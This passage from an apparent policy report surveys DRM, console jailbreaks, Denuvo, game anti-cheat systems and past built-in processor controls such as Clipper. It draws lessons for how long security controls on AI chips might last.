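They limited the argument to mass-market goods with thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and excluded military and industrial secrets. They also expected less trouble from corporate customers, who mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. Nobody can download a chip's computing power, so the argument does not carry over directly to AI chips. But they pointed out that people share methods of defeating DRM over the same networks as films, and a method for defeating a chip's controls could spread the same way.

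### Replaceable keys and a master key

A shared method of attack does more damage if it works on other devices. Biddle and colleagues expected attackers to defeat individual copies of every security system, in hardware or software. They called a system weak if it was open to a class break, where an attacker could "break once, break everywhere". Their main example was CSS, the encryption on DVDs. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted practically any film disc. Its code soon appeared on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts, and the studios could not change the cipher without making millions of players useless.

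A pay-television broadcaster has to send the same encrypted signal to many homes, so those homes share a key. Biddle and colleagues observed that a company's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share one key. A satellite operator may have millions of homes on a single key, while a cable operator can more cheaply limit the damage by dividing its customers into small groups.

AACS, the successor to CSS, was designed so that its protection could be renewed after a leak. Each player has its own set of device keys, which it combines with a block of data on the disc to calculate another key needed to decrypt the film. If a player's device keys leak, the licensing body, AACS LA, changes the block on future discs so that the leaked keys no longer produce the correct key but other players' keys still do.

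Within a year, hobbyists had obtained keys from player software on PCs, and by early 2007 people could copy discs in both Blu-ray and the rival HD DVD format. In April 2007 AACS LA cancelled the affected keys, so people who had bought the software had to install an update to play new releases. Hobbyists reported extracting the replacement keys from a preview copy about a week before discs with those keys reached shops in May.

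So renewability worked as its designers intended, but it did not restore the protection for long. It also protected only later discs, since AACS LA could not alter the ones people already owned. Anyone with the old keys could keep copying those.

HDCP is the opposite case. Its licensing body used one master key to generate the keys for every player and screen. Much like AACS LA, it could cancel a single device's keys by adding the device to a list that other equipment checks. In September 2010 someone published the master key, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then generate valid new device keys faster than the licensing body could cancel them. Replacing the master key would have stopped existing televisions and players from working together.

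The remedy was to sell new equipment. HDCP 2.2, which protects 4K video, uses a different scheme that is incompatible with the older one. Some people who had bought early 4K televisions could not watch protected 4K films on them.

| | AACS | HDCP |
|---|---|---|
| What leaked | Keys of particular software players | The master key behind all device keys |
| Possible response | Exclude those keys from new discs | None that kept existing equipment working |
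| Cost to lawful users | A software update | New equipment |

The same distinction applies to chips. If each AI chip has its own secret key and an attacker extracts one, a regulator can stop trusting that chip and keep trusting the rest. If someone steals the key that the manufacturer uses to vouch for its chips, the attacker can fake chips that pass every check. A regulator would then have to distrust honest owners' chips too, or accept that passing the checks no longer proved much.

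Cancelling a key also has to deprive the owner of something they want. AACS LA had leverage because film fans want new releases, which a cancelled key can't unlock. A regulator that cancelled a smuggled chip's key would stop the chip from working only if the chip needed new usage licences to keep running.

### Flaws in permanent code

Cancelling keys doesn't help when the flaw is in the device's earliest start-up code. Designers put this code in read-only memory so that nobody can tamper with it, but that also means the maker can't fix mistakes in it.

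The Nintendo Switch is the clearest example. In April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of its main chip, which Nvidia designed. By then Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles, and it could not repair any of them with an update. It corrected the code in new consoles later that year. For the consoles already sold, it could only withhold other things their owners wanted, for example by banning modified consoles from online play. An experienced chip designer can therefore ship a permanent flaw in the part of a device on which everything else depends, although one mistake in a consumer chip is little evidence about the quality of Nvidia's current AI chips.

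Sony had more ways to respond on the PlayStation 3. Attackers first publicly broke the console's protection in August 2010, using a software flaw that Sony fixed within weeks. That December, researchers revealed a more serious problem. A mistake in how Sony produced its digital signatures had exposed its secret signing keys, so outsiders could sign their own software and the console would accept it as Sony's. Sony switched to new keys in later updates and changed the start-up code in later consoles. Many owners of earlier consoles kept control of them by declining the updates, but they lost access to Sony's online services.

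The iPhone's protection has been publicly broken more often than that of any console in the table, yet Apple has kept control over most iPhones. Hobbyists first bypassed its restrictions, or "jailbroke" it, in July 2007, and did so again on many later versions. Apple usually fixed the flaw within weeks, and most owners installed the fix because it came with other improvements they wanted. The date of the first break is therefore a poor guide to how well Apple's protection has worked.

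In September 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). Apple could fix the flaw only in new models, and had already done so. The damage was smaller than on the Switch, partly because an attacker needed physical access to the phone and lost control when it restarted.

Sony is now trying to fix the PlayStation 5 with software updates, as Apple does with the iPhone. In September 2026 hackers released what Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, calls the console's first big jailbreak. It was easy to use, worked on many versions of the system software, and let owners play pirated games. Sony responded with an update that owners had to install to use online features, and had issued another by 21 October. Barr expects the cycle of jailbreaks and updates to continue indefinitely unless Sony changes its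 approach.

A console gets an update only if its owner accepts it. Game companies can usually count on owners to accept, since many players would rather give up piracy than online play. How far Rohlf's worry about repairing HEMs applies therefore depends partly on what else the maker can withhold from owners who refuse updates.

### Why the Xbox One lasted

Microsoft designed the Xbox One after hackers had broken the security of both its earlier consoles. Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained in a 2019 public talk how his team had built the new console's defences. According to Pure Xbox (2026), the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen has since defeated them with a physical attack on the start-up code, which he presented at the RE//verse conference. The attack gives complete control of the console, and Microsoft cannot prevent it with an update. It requires several hardware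 modifications and does not work on the later One S and One X. TechSpot (2026) describes it as the first public and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

By then the Xbox One was obsolete. Microsoft had released its successor in November 2020 and stopped making the older console by the end of that year. So the protection had lasted the whole time the console was on sale and for more than five years afterwards. An AI chip control that held that long would outlast most of the chips it was built into.

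This makes the Xbox One the best precedent for supporters of chip controls, better than the iPhone because nobody had to keep repairing the hardware. It is also evidence that a company can learn from its failures. But Microsoft spent years strengthening a product it knew well, and a first generation of chip controls would have no such history.

Attackers also had weaker motives than usual to break into the Xbox One. Since 2016 Microsoft has let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs on it, so hobbyists who wanted to experiment had less need to break in. Such hobbyists often do much of the work that pirates later use. Similarly, Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so the Linux enthusiasts who attacked the original Xbox left Sony's console alone.

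The PlayStation 3 offers some support for the same explanation. Sony let owners install Linux, then withdrew the option in April 2010 on security grounds. The first public defeat of the console's copy protection came four months later. The timing may be partly coincidence, because the sellers of the device that defeated it also hoped to profit from piracy.

Demand also affected how long DVD protection lasted. Biddle and colleagues noted that CSS, the DVD encryption system, was cracked very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections made it practical to share films online. Before that, a person who cracked a DVD had little use for the result. Biddle and colleagues added that many other DRM systems lasted for months or years while protecting works that hardly anyone wanted.

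Copy protection can therefore last a long time because it is strong, because few people try to break it, or both. Designers of a control on AI chips could not count on attackers lacking interest. Gaasedelen's success suggests that a well-funded state team might have needed much less than twelve years.

### The arrival of AI tools

Most of the times in the table date from a period when few people had the skill to break the protection on a well-designed console. AI tools are making that skill less scarce. In October 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had helped someone jailbreak the Switch 2, 16 months after Nintendo released it. The method had limitations, and ordinary owners could not apply it with one click.

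*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a broader trend of people with little technical skill using AI to modify games and get around console restrictions. Xbox has set up a division, Xbox Labs, to explore new technology of this kind.

These are early reports about a few products, so they can't show how much faster attacks have become. But they mean the older figures may be too optimistic as forecasts for a chip that a company starts designing today. Defenders can use the same tools to look for flaws before a product ships. This matters most for read-only start-up code, which the maker can't correct later.

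### Protection that pays without lasting

PC game publishers have stopped expecting permanent protection. Many pay for Denuvo Anti-Tamper, a DRM system that first appeared in 2014 and now belongs to the security company Irdeto. Denuvo ties each copy of a game to the buyer's PC and checks the licence from within the game's own code. By 2018, crackers (people who remove copy protection) were sometimes defeating it within days. According to TorrentFreak (2018), the company then began to present Denuvo as a way to protect early sales rather than as invulnerable.

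William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what this protection is worth. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*.

Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could give the wrong answer. If crackers went after the most popular games first, for example, cracked games might sell well in spite of piracy. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted a quick crack. According to TechSpot, popularity, price, genre and style of play made no apparent difference, and once crackers were interested in a game, the time they took to defeat its protection seemed random. He could then treat the date of the crack as almost random and estimate what each game would have earned if Denuvo had held.

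His main results were as follows:

| When crackers defeat Denuvo | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Very soon after release | About 20% |
| During the following weeks | Less with each week that passes |
| After week 12 | Close to zero |

Across the whole sample, Denuvo protected an average of 15% of total revenue, with a median of 20%. For a game that would earn $50 million without piracy, a crack in the first days would cost about $10 million, and Denuvo's average benefit would be $7.5 million. A publisher would gain from using Denuvo if its fee plus any sales lost to people who dislike it totaled less than $7.5 million.

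Volckmann saw little justification for keeping copy protection after a game's first three months. Most games earn so little by then that piracy hardly matters, while the protection can slow games down and players generally dislike it. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that he found almost no loss when a publisher chose to remove Denuvo after week 12.

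Denuvo charges a subscription, so it costs more the longer a game uses it. Publishers often remove it quietly after a couple of months, according to *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026).

The estimates depend on crack dates being random. Volckmann could test only the characteristics he had data on, and crackers might have responded to something else. All the games in his sample used Denuvo. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* extends the 20% loss to games released without any protection, which is plausible but goes beyond the comparison he made.

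His findings also qualify the commercial advice that Biddle and colleagues gave in 2002. They were right that someone would eventually extract a copy of almost anything popular, but they also thought that sellers would probably earn more without protection. For these games, delaying that copy by a few months was worth about a seventh of total revenue. A copy that appears in week 13 can still supply everyone, but most people willing to pay have bought the game by then.

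Protection can therefore be worth buying even if its owner expects it to fail. A government might reason similarly about an export control if it aimed to delay a rival while a chip was among the best available. The control would need to last much longer, however, because a game earns most of its money in twelve weeks, while an AI chip does valuable work for years. A break in the chip's second year would leave most of that work uncontrolled.

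### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

Denuvo's record has been uneven, because each side has repeatedly overtaken the other. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* gives this account of it:

| Period | How long Denuvo usually held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| After an early upgrade | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Often less than a day |
| From about 2018 | Weeks or months, until a full crack in 2019 |
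| 2020 to 2025 | Most games remained uncracked |
| 2026 | Same-day defeats of some major games |

The long quiet period from 2020 was partly due to a shortage of attackers. Only two people seem to have been working to crack Denuvo at a serious pace, and their cracks came well after the games' release. Even a strong system may have depended on very few people having the skill, patience and free time to attack it.

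This changed in December 2025, when a group called MKDev published a general way to bypass Denuvo's checks while leaving the game mostly unaltered. Others soon applied the idea to new releases. Pirated copies of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within an hour of release, and pirated copies of *Crimson Desert* appeared on its first day.

To use the early versions, people had to switch off most of the low-level security features in Windows and give a stranger's software complete control of their PC. Tom's Hardware warns that a mistake in that software could expose hundreds of thousands of machines to criminals. These risks probably deterred some people from using them, so the lost revenue may have been below Volckmann's 20%.

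Crackers then released ordinary cracks, which remove the protection from the game and spare users that risk. By September 2026 a cracker known as voices38 had released them for at least 26 games, several less than a year old, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Denuvo sued, and voices38 replied that everything would continue as normal. One group, DenuvOwO, closed later that month, but Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, reports that new cracks kept appearing.

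Denuvo has promised stronger security without deeper access to players' PCs. It has recovered from defeats like this before, in 2018 and again after 2019. Until it recovers again, publishers can't count on the twelve weeks of protection that made the subscription worth buying.

### Intel drops SGX

A protection can also end because its supplier stops providing it. In 2015 Intel began adding Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a type of TEE, to its consumer processors. When 4K Blu-ray discs came to PCs, the licensing rules required player software to keep its secrets in protected hardware, which meant SGX. To play a disc, a customer needed the player software and a compatible processor, disc drive, graphics output and screen.

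Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting with the 11th generation, launched in 2020 and 2021, but kept it in its Xeon server processors, where cloud companies use it to protect their customers' data. Officially licensed software needed SGX to play 4K Blu-ray discs on a computer, so it could play them only on older PCs. Separate Blu-ray players never used SGX and were unaffected.

Academic researchers had been finding ways to extract secrets from SGX since at least 2018, and Intel had issued a series of fixes. It is unclear how much this influenced Intel's decision to remove SGX from home PC chips. If security had been the only reason, Intel would have had an even stronger motive to remove it from servers. Few home PC owners used SGX, so the cost of maintaining it may have been hard to justify.

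The film studios had built their rules around a feature that another company controlled, and lawful customers lost something when that company's priorities changed. People who buy games protected by Denuvo face a similar risk, because some of those games must contact a server periodically and will stop working if it shuts down. A government that required a particular security feature in AI chips could oblige manufacturers to keep including it in new ones. It would also have to decide who would maintain the servers, keys and updates for chips still in use after their maker stopped supporting them.

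## What keeps anti-cheat working when it never wins outright?

A publisher that buys Denuvo needs it to resist cracking for about twelve weeks, but an online game needs protection for as long as people play it. No anti-cheat system has kept cheats out for that long. Publishers treat cheating as a permanent problem to limit, much as shops treat theft. They ban the cheaters they catch and update their defences whenever cheat makers get past them.

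In May 2026, new detection features reduced cheating in the shooting game Battlefield 6, but cheat makers soon adapted. The game's publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), tracks a "match infection rate", the percentage of matches that included at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. According to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), one of a series of monthly updates, the rate peaked at 5.61% on 11 May. EA switched on the new features the next day, and by 19 May the rate had fallen to 3.14%. By the end of the month it had risen to 5.09%, reversing about four-fifths of the drop in twelve days.

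Letting the defences lapse seems to be worse. Windows Central's *Activision's Team RICOCHET shares more anti-cheat data from Black Ops 7's beta* reports that an outage disabled the anti-cheat system in Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 some time after the game's 2024 launch. Players complained that they kept meeting cheaters, and the game seemingly never fully recovered.

### What each layer can detect

In most online shooters, the player's PC sends commands such as "move" or "fire" to the publisher's server, which works out what happens. The server can therefore refuse anything the rules make impossible, even if the player has tampered with the PC. Koskinas, who develops anti-cheat at Riot Games, which makes Valorant and League of Legends, writes in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that such checks have made cheats like infinite ammunition and teleporting rare.

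Cheats that reveal hidden information are harder for the server to stop. The server has to send a player's PC the positions of nearby opponents slightly before they come into view, or they would appear out of nowhere. A "wallhack" uses that information to show opponents through walls. The player's commands are all still legal, so the server has no illegal commands to reject.

Statistical detection looks for signs of cheating in the record of play. *Identify As A Human Does*, a 2024 paper on shooting games, explains that this record is useful even if the player has tampered with the PC, because a cheater can falsify what the PC reports about itself but has to outperform other players to win, and the server records that performance. In Valorant, Riot uses such evidence to ban the most blatant cheaters almost immediately.

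Subtle cheats are harder to find with statistical detection. In January 2026 EA learned to detect six more "stealth" cheats, which limit their effect on a match so that other players don't report them. But a cheat that has to stay within the range of human play is less useful to its buyer, so statistical detection can limit the damage even when it misses the cheater.

Checks on the player's PC can find things that never reach the server, such as altered game files or another program reading the game's memory. But the cheater controls that PC, so a cheat with higher privileges than the anti-cheat can hide from it or change its report.

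| Layer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Does it depend on the player's PC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rules | Impossible actions | Use of hidden information | No |
| Statistical detection | Superhuman aim or reactions | Cheats that imitate good players | No |
| Checks on the PC | Altered files, cheat programs, suspicious drivers | Cheats with higher privileges or on separate hardware | Yes |
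| Remote attestation | A PC that started with unapproved software or settings | Cheats that start later or run elsewhere | Partly, on its TPM and firmware |
| Player reports | Suspicious play | Cheats that nobody notices | No |

Publishers could have the server check every action before it takes effect. According to *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025), this adds work for the server and delay for the player, and even a small delay can spoil a fast shooter. Many games therefore trust the player's PC to some extent and let it predict the result.

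### Bans and milder penalties

Banning an account does little in a free game, because the cheater can open another one. Publishers therefore also ban the machine, which they recognise from the serial numbers of its parts. Riot can ban the permanent key inside a PC's TPM. For accounts it already suspects, Riot accepts only a TPM built into the processor, so a cheater would have to buy a new processor to escape the ban.

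A cheat maker can learn from an immediate ban which action gave the cheat away. For this reason, FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches, typically waits up to a week before issuing a ban, according to Dorner and Klausner, who compared anti-cheat systems with rootkits.

Milder penalties can also work. Activision warns Call of Duty players who use devices that automate their aim or button presses, then bans them temporarily. It reported in June 2026 that nearly two-thirds of players who returned to Black Ops 7 after such a ban did so without the device. The figure leaves out players who never returned, and Activision may have missed some who had switched to a device it couldn't detect. Shops sell these devices openly, so some buyers may not have known they were breaking a rule.

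### From the kernel to the hardware

Cheat makers moved their cheats into the kernel because anti-cheat programs with ordinary privileges could not find them there. Publishers followed with their own kernel drivers. Riot's Vanguard, introduced in 2020, went further than most by loading when the PC started. If it had loaded only with the game, a cheat could have started first and hidden itself.

Kernel access did not end the contest. Some cheats now start before Windows does, and others run on separate hardware or simply analyse the picture on the screen. Publishers responded by requiring security features in the PC itself:

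| System | Kernel driver | Main hardware requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Riot's Vanguard | Loaded at start-up from 2020, optional on secured PCs from June 2026 | TPM 2.0 in League of Legends from May 2024 |
| Activision's Ricochet | Runs with Call of Duty | TPM 2.0 and secure boot: trial from August 2025, compulsory in Black Ops 7 from November 2025 |
| EA's Javelin | Runs only with a protected game, from September 2022 | Secure boot, first in Battlefield 2042, then TPM 2.0 in Battlefield 6 |

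More than 4.8 million players turned on secure boot in the year after EA began requiring it, according to EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026). Secure boot is useful because EA can trust certain other evidence only when it is on. AntiCheatWard, a member of EA's anti-cheat team, wrote in the post *Battlefield 6 Update* that secure boot was never meant to be a "silver bullet".

Exceptions for honest players can undo much of the benefit of anti-cheat. Because some motherboards had faulty TPM support, EA at first let players with non-compliant PCs into Battlefield 6. After the new detection features arrived in May, most cheat makers switched to faking TPM compliance, which those exceptions allowed. EA decided to close the gap but gave honest players time to update their firmware. While it waited, the infection rate rose from 5.52% to 6.59% during June, which EA called a trade-off of the warning period.

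Strict enforcement began on 28 August, more than three months after cheat makers had switched. By then 98.76% of players had compliant PCs, and EA said most of the other 1.24% were faking compliance or had links to cheating or automated play. EA had delayed enforcement because a minority were honest people with a technical problem.

Koskinas reports that Riot finds more cheats than ever, many unique to one user, because anyone with a subscription to an AI coding tool can try to make one. Riot therefore concentrates on detecting the methods cheats use to get into the kernel, which change less often than the cheats themselves.

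### Vanguard's on-demand mode

In June 2026 Riot began letting some players stop Vanguard from loading when their computer starts. For them, Vanguard runs only while a Riot game is open, according to Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat*.

A new Windows 11 feature made this possible by adding each driver that loads to a running hash in the TPM, as measured boot does for start-up software. When the game starts, Vanguard can check the record for dangerous drivers that loaded earlier. The record contains only the drivers' names and hashes, so Riot gets the evidence it needs without monitoring the PC all day.

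In return, the PC must meet stricter conditions: a recent version of Windows 11, a TPM, secure boot, a hardware barrier that stops plug-in devices from reading the game's memory, and Windows features that block unapproved code in the kernel. About 35% of Riot's players already qualified when the mode launched. Only about 3% had PCs that lacked the hardware, so most of the rest could qualify by changing settings or updating Windows. Riot says the mode will stay optional for most players, with stricter rules for the highest ranks and suspicious devices.

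The new mode moves trust from Riot to Microsoft and the hardware makers, and makes the anti-cheat less intrusive without obviously weakening it. A chip regulator might likewise shift some trust to the hardware makers. If a chip could keep a reliable record of its own use, the regulator might need less constant access to the data centre.

Other companies may soon ask for the same evidence. *Windows 11 Will Soon Grade Your PC's Security* (Fowler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft announced a single pass-or-fail security grade for Windows 11 PCs. Applications can read the grade, including Adobe's and the game launcher Battle.net. Some people switch off one of the relevant protections to keep an old device working, and software other than games could now check for that too. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Microsoft does not plan a broader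 release before 2027.

### What the publishers' figures show

EA says Javelin prevented 26.7 million attempts to cheat in the year to September 2026. Such totals are nearly useless as a measure of success, because they rise when more people cheat as well as when detection improves.

EA's figures also depend on what the company counts. An earlier EA page reported nearly 5 million blocked attempts in 1.5 billion gaming sessions, or about one per 300 sessions. *Fighting for Fairness* (Murphy, 2025) later gave totals of 33 million attempts and 2.2 billion sessions. If both counts started at the same time, the sessions added between them had about one blocked attempt per 25. Cheating is unlikely to have become twelve times as common, so much of the increase probably came from better detection, different games or a change in counting.

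For Battlefield 6, blocked attempts and affected matches moved in opposite directions:

| Month | Blocked attempts | Infection rate at start of month | Infection rate at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 580,389 | 2.53% | 3.09% |
| January 2026 | 384,918 | 2.38% | 3.60% |
| May 2026 | 218,695 | 4.81% | 5.09% |
| June 2026 | 226,592 | 5.52% | 6.59% |

Neither blocked attempts nor EA's count of troubled cheat sellers is a good guide to how many matches cheaters reach. Between December and June, blocked attempts fell by about 60%, while the month-end infection rate more than doubled. From May to June, the share of cheat products and sellers reporting failures, detection or downtime rose from 92% to 96%, yet cheaters reached more matches.

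The infection rate is more useful because it comes closer to what players experience, but EA often revises it. For example, EA lowered the figure for 31 December from 3.09% to 2.28% because of new evidence. In August 2026 it changed the definition after finding that reports against highly skilled honest players had inflated the rate. EA keeps the exact method secret to prevent abuse, so outsiders can't check the result.

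Companies' infection rates are also hard to compare. Koskinas puts the rate at about 0.7% of ranked PC matches in Riot's two main games, far below EA's figures. But those matches have ten players, and a Battlefield match can have 64. If a fraction q of players cheat and they are spread randomly among matches of n players, the infection rate is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten players, a rate of 0.7% implies that about one player in 1,400 cheats. With 64 players, a rate of 5% implies about one in 1,250. The two games could therefore have almost the same proportion of cheaters. Riot's figure also seems to cover only cheaters it eventually banned, whereas EA's includes suspects.

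Early results can overstate how well anti-cheat works. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of matches in the Black Ops 7 beta, a public trial before launch, were free of cheaters. Windows Central reported that 98% of Battlefield 6 matches were free of cheaters in the game's opening week. Eight months later, the share of matches with cheaters was about three times as high.

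### The price of a cheat

Outsiders can see what cheats cost, a measure that publishers don't control. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Birmingham, surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats in Europe and North America. These are professional shops that offer subscriptions, and many have customer reviews and a page showing which cheats currently work. A month's access cost between $10 and $240.

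The researchers multiplied each site's traffic by its average price and by the share of visitors who usually buy from an online shop, between 0.7% and 4%. This gave combined sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. The buying rate is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from ordinary online shopping. Payment records in one court case showed that a site sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the method would have predicted at most 3,699.

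Intorqa, a game security firm, gives a much larger estimate. It values the worldwide cheat market at $8.5 billion, including $3.5 billion for subscriptions, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). The subscriptions alone are nearly 50 times the Birmingham study's upper figure. That study left out Asian sites and forum sales, which could explain part of the gap, but Intorqa also has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

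The study's more important finding is that cheats tend to cost more for games with stronger anti-cheat systems. Collins and colleagues ranked the systems of eleven popular shooters by strength and compared the ranking with the average price of a cheat for each game. The correlation was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match. A game's popularity was almost unrelated to the price.

Stronger systems also disabled cheats for longer. Over 37 days, cheats for Battlefield 1, which had no anti-cheat on the player's PC, worked 98% of the time on average, while those for Valorant worked 50% of the time. Interruptions often coincided with updates. After one patch to the shooter The Finals, half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were monitoring stopped working within a day.

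The price of cheats is a better measure of a defence than whether cheaters have broken it. Every game had cheats on sale, and even for Valorant at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days, so a yes-or-no test would not have distinguished between the systems. Price reflects how much work a defence creates for cheat makers, and a higher price puts off some buyers. It can also be adjusted for downtime. A subscription that costs $60 a month but works half the time costs $120 for each month of working cheats.

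Eleven games are a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that stronger defences caused the higher prices. The ranking also left out server-side detection. But EA views its own work similarly. Murphy expects cheats to become scarcer and more expensive as they get harder to make, and some frustrated cheaters to give up or move to another game.

A similar test for AI chips would measure how much more a smuggler had to spend to obtain a working chip and keep it running. That figure would be harder to find, because governments and smugglers don't advertise their prices. It would also be of little use in judging the controls against a state willing to pay almost anything.

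### What honest players put up with

Kernel drivers can observe nearly everything on a PC, which has worried players since Vanguard appeared. Dorner and Klausner scored four anti-cheat systems against seven features typical of rootkits, such as hiding from other programs, launching when the operating system starts and sending data out. They counted a score of four or more as rootkit-like. FACEIT scored five, the same as Flame, malware discovered in 2012. Vanguard scored four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two.

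The scores measure how intrusive the software is, not whether it is malicious. All seven features count equally, though some are much more alarming than others. On qualifying PCs, Vanguard's on-demand mode would remove its point for starting with the operating system and bring it below the threshold.

Anti-cheat can also weaken a PC's other defences. At the time of the study, FACEIT told players to switch off memory integrity, a Windows feature that protects the kernel, because it interfered with monitoring. Vanguard's on-demand mode requires players to switch the same feature on. These conflicting requirements made it difficult for players to use both.

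Publishers have mostly responded by promising restraint. After criticism in 2020, Riot explained how Vanguard worked and raised its rewards for people who report flaws, according to TechPowerUp's *Valorant Anti-Cheat Software Can Now Be Turned Off*. EA argues that it needs kernel access to find cheats that are already in the kernel. It says outside assessors have examined what its Javelin software inspects, and that Javelin uninstalls itself when the player removes the last game it protects. According to Windows Central, Activision says its hardware check reports only whether a PC passes and gives the company no access to login details. Epic Games, which owns Easy Anti-Cheat, runs the software's Windows driver only during play and plans not to use one on Linux, according to its *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026).

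These promises don't prevent technical faults. When Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends in May 2024, an error kept some players out of the game, according to Tom's Hardware's *League of Legends adds unpopular TPM 2.0 requirement*. Others changed their firmware settings to meet the TPM requirement, and then Windows would not start. Riot told PC Gamer that it had not confirmed any case of Vanguard permanently disabling a PC.

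Windows updates can also cause problems. According to TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026), a preview update in September 2026 reportedly crashed Battlefield 6 and other games with anti-cheat. A month earlier, EA had traced a rise in crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat, a test version of Windows and the low-level code in some processors.

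False bans are harder to count. EA reports a false positive rate below 1%, and Murphy's earlier account suggests this means that fewer than one ban in 100 is wrong, not that EA wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest players. Among 100,000 players with 100 cheaters, a test that flagged 1% of honest players would accuse 999 innocent people, about ten for every cheater. EA lets players appeal but keeps the details of its reviews secret, and a wrongly banned player who never appeals may be missing from the figures.

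The danger is greatest for people who play unusually well or use unusual equipment. EA found one account that had reported almost every player it met, and says it never punishes anyone based on reports alone. EA also blocks some programs that change how a keyboard or controller works, although it knows some disabled players rely on such tools. It allows certain alternatives, including Microsoft's and Sony's adaptive controllers.

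### Updates and refusal of service

A publisher can keep its anti-cheat work going because the game brings in money and players need its servers. EA employs software engineers to build Javelin, its anti-cheat system, analysts to investigate cheats, and data scientists to measure the results. Smaller studios often can't afford such a team, so they buy a general-purpose service or use simpler rules. A government that wanted chip controls to last would need a permanent budget for similar work, including work on older chips that no longer earn their maker anything.

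A chip maker would also need something to withhold, as game publishers can withhold online play. It could refuse software updates, repairs or further sales, but that would give it little leverage over an owner who already had enough chips and could run them without its help.

An AI chip control that refused service to honest owners by mistake would do far more harm than a lost evening of play. Regulators would face strong pressure to make exceptions for faulty chips, as EA did for faulty motherboards, and smugglers would have the same reason as cheaters to imitate the faults. A quick way to repair or inspect those chips would let regulators keep the exceptions short. Evidence from outside the chip, such as a cloud company's billing records or a visit to the data centre, would help them tell whether a chip was broken or its owner was lying, much as a server's record of play helps a publisher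 that can't trust the player's PC.

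## What happened when limits and identifiers were built into processors?

Players can uninstall anti-cheat software when they stop playing, but a control built into a processor usually stays for the life of the machine. Between 1993 and 2022 the US government, Intel and Nvidia each tried to sell chips with such a control. In 2025 China's internet regulator demanded that Nvidia explain an alleged hidden control in a chip made for the Chinese market.

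A built-in control can fail because it does not work as its designers intended, or because the people who would have to buy it or live with it refuse to accept it. Better design may fix a technical failure, but it does little to persuade buyers who object to the control's purpose.

| Case | What the chip did | Engineering failure | Failure of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, 1993–1996 | Encrypted calls with keys the government could obtain | Users could shut the government out | Very few private buyers |
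| Pentium III serial number, 1999–2000 | Gave each processor a number that software could read | A distant server could not trust the number | Boycott and official complaints, but strong sales |
| Lite Hash Rate, 2021–2022 | Halved a graphics card's speed at one kind of mining | Nvidia's own driver removed the limit, and mining software later defeated it | Little, except among miners |
| H20, 2025–2026 | Allegedly allowed tracking and remote shut-off, which Nvidia denies | None shown | The Chinese government discouraged purchases |

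### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a "voluntary program" to improve the privacy of calls while meeting the needs of law enforcement. Officials feared that good encryption would make wiretaps useless. AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted ordinary calls and agreed to use the government's chip.

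The design relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key. If a lawyer called a client and both had Clipper devices, the devices agreed on a new key for that call. As Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, each encrypted transmission began with a copy of this key, encrypted with a key the government knew. Police with legal authority to tap the line could therefore recover the call's key and listen, however strong the encryption was.

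To limit abuse, the government split each chip's escrowed key between two agencies, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. Some proposals for AI chips would similarly require several governments to sign a licence. But both Clipper agencies belonged to the executive branch of one government, so the split did little to reassure critics. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts could not check it.

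Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the computer industry quickly opposed the chip. Nearly 50,000 people signed an electronic petition against it. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it. The administration went ahead anyway. That February, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced steps to carry out the results of a review of encryption policy.

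A few months later Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported that a weak check in the design would let a user keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the chip had met its basic objective of providing secure communication while allowing lawful wiretaps. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had reviewed Clipper for the government, also thought the flaw did not undermine it. Most criminals might not have bothered to exploit the flaw, but those with the most to hide had the strongest reason to, and they could also buy other encryption.

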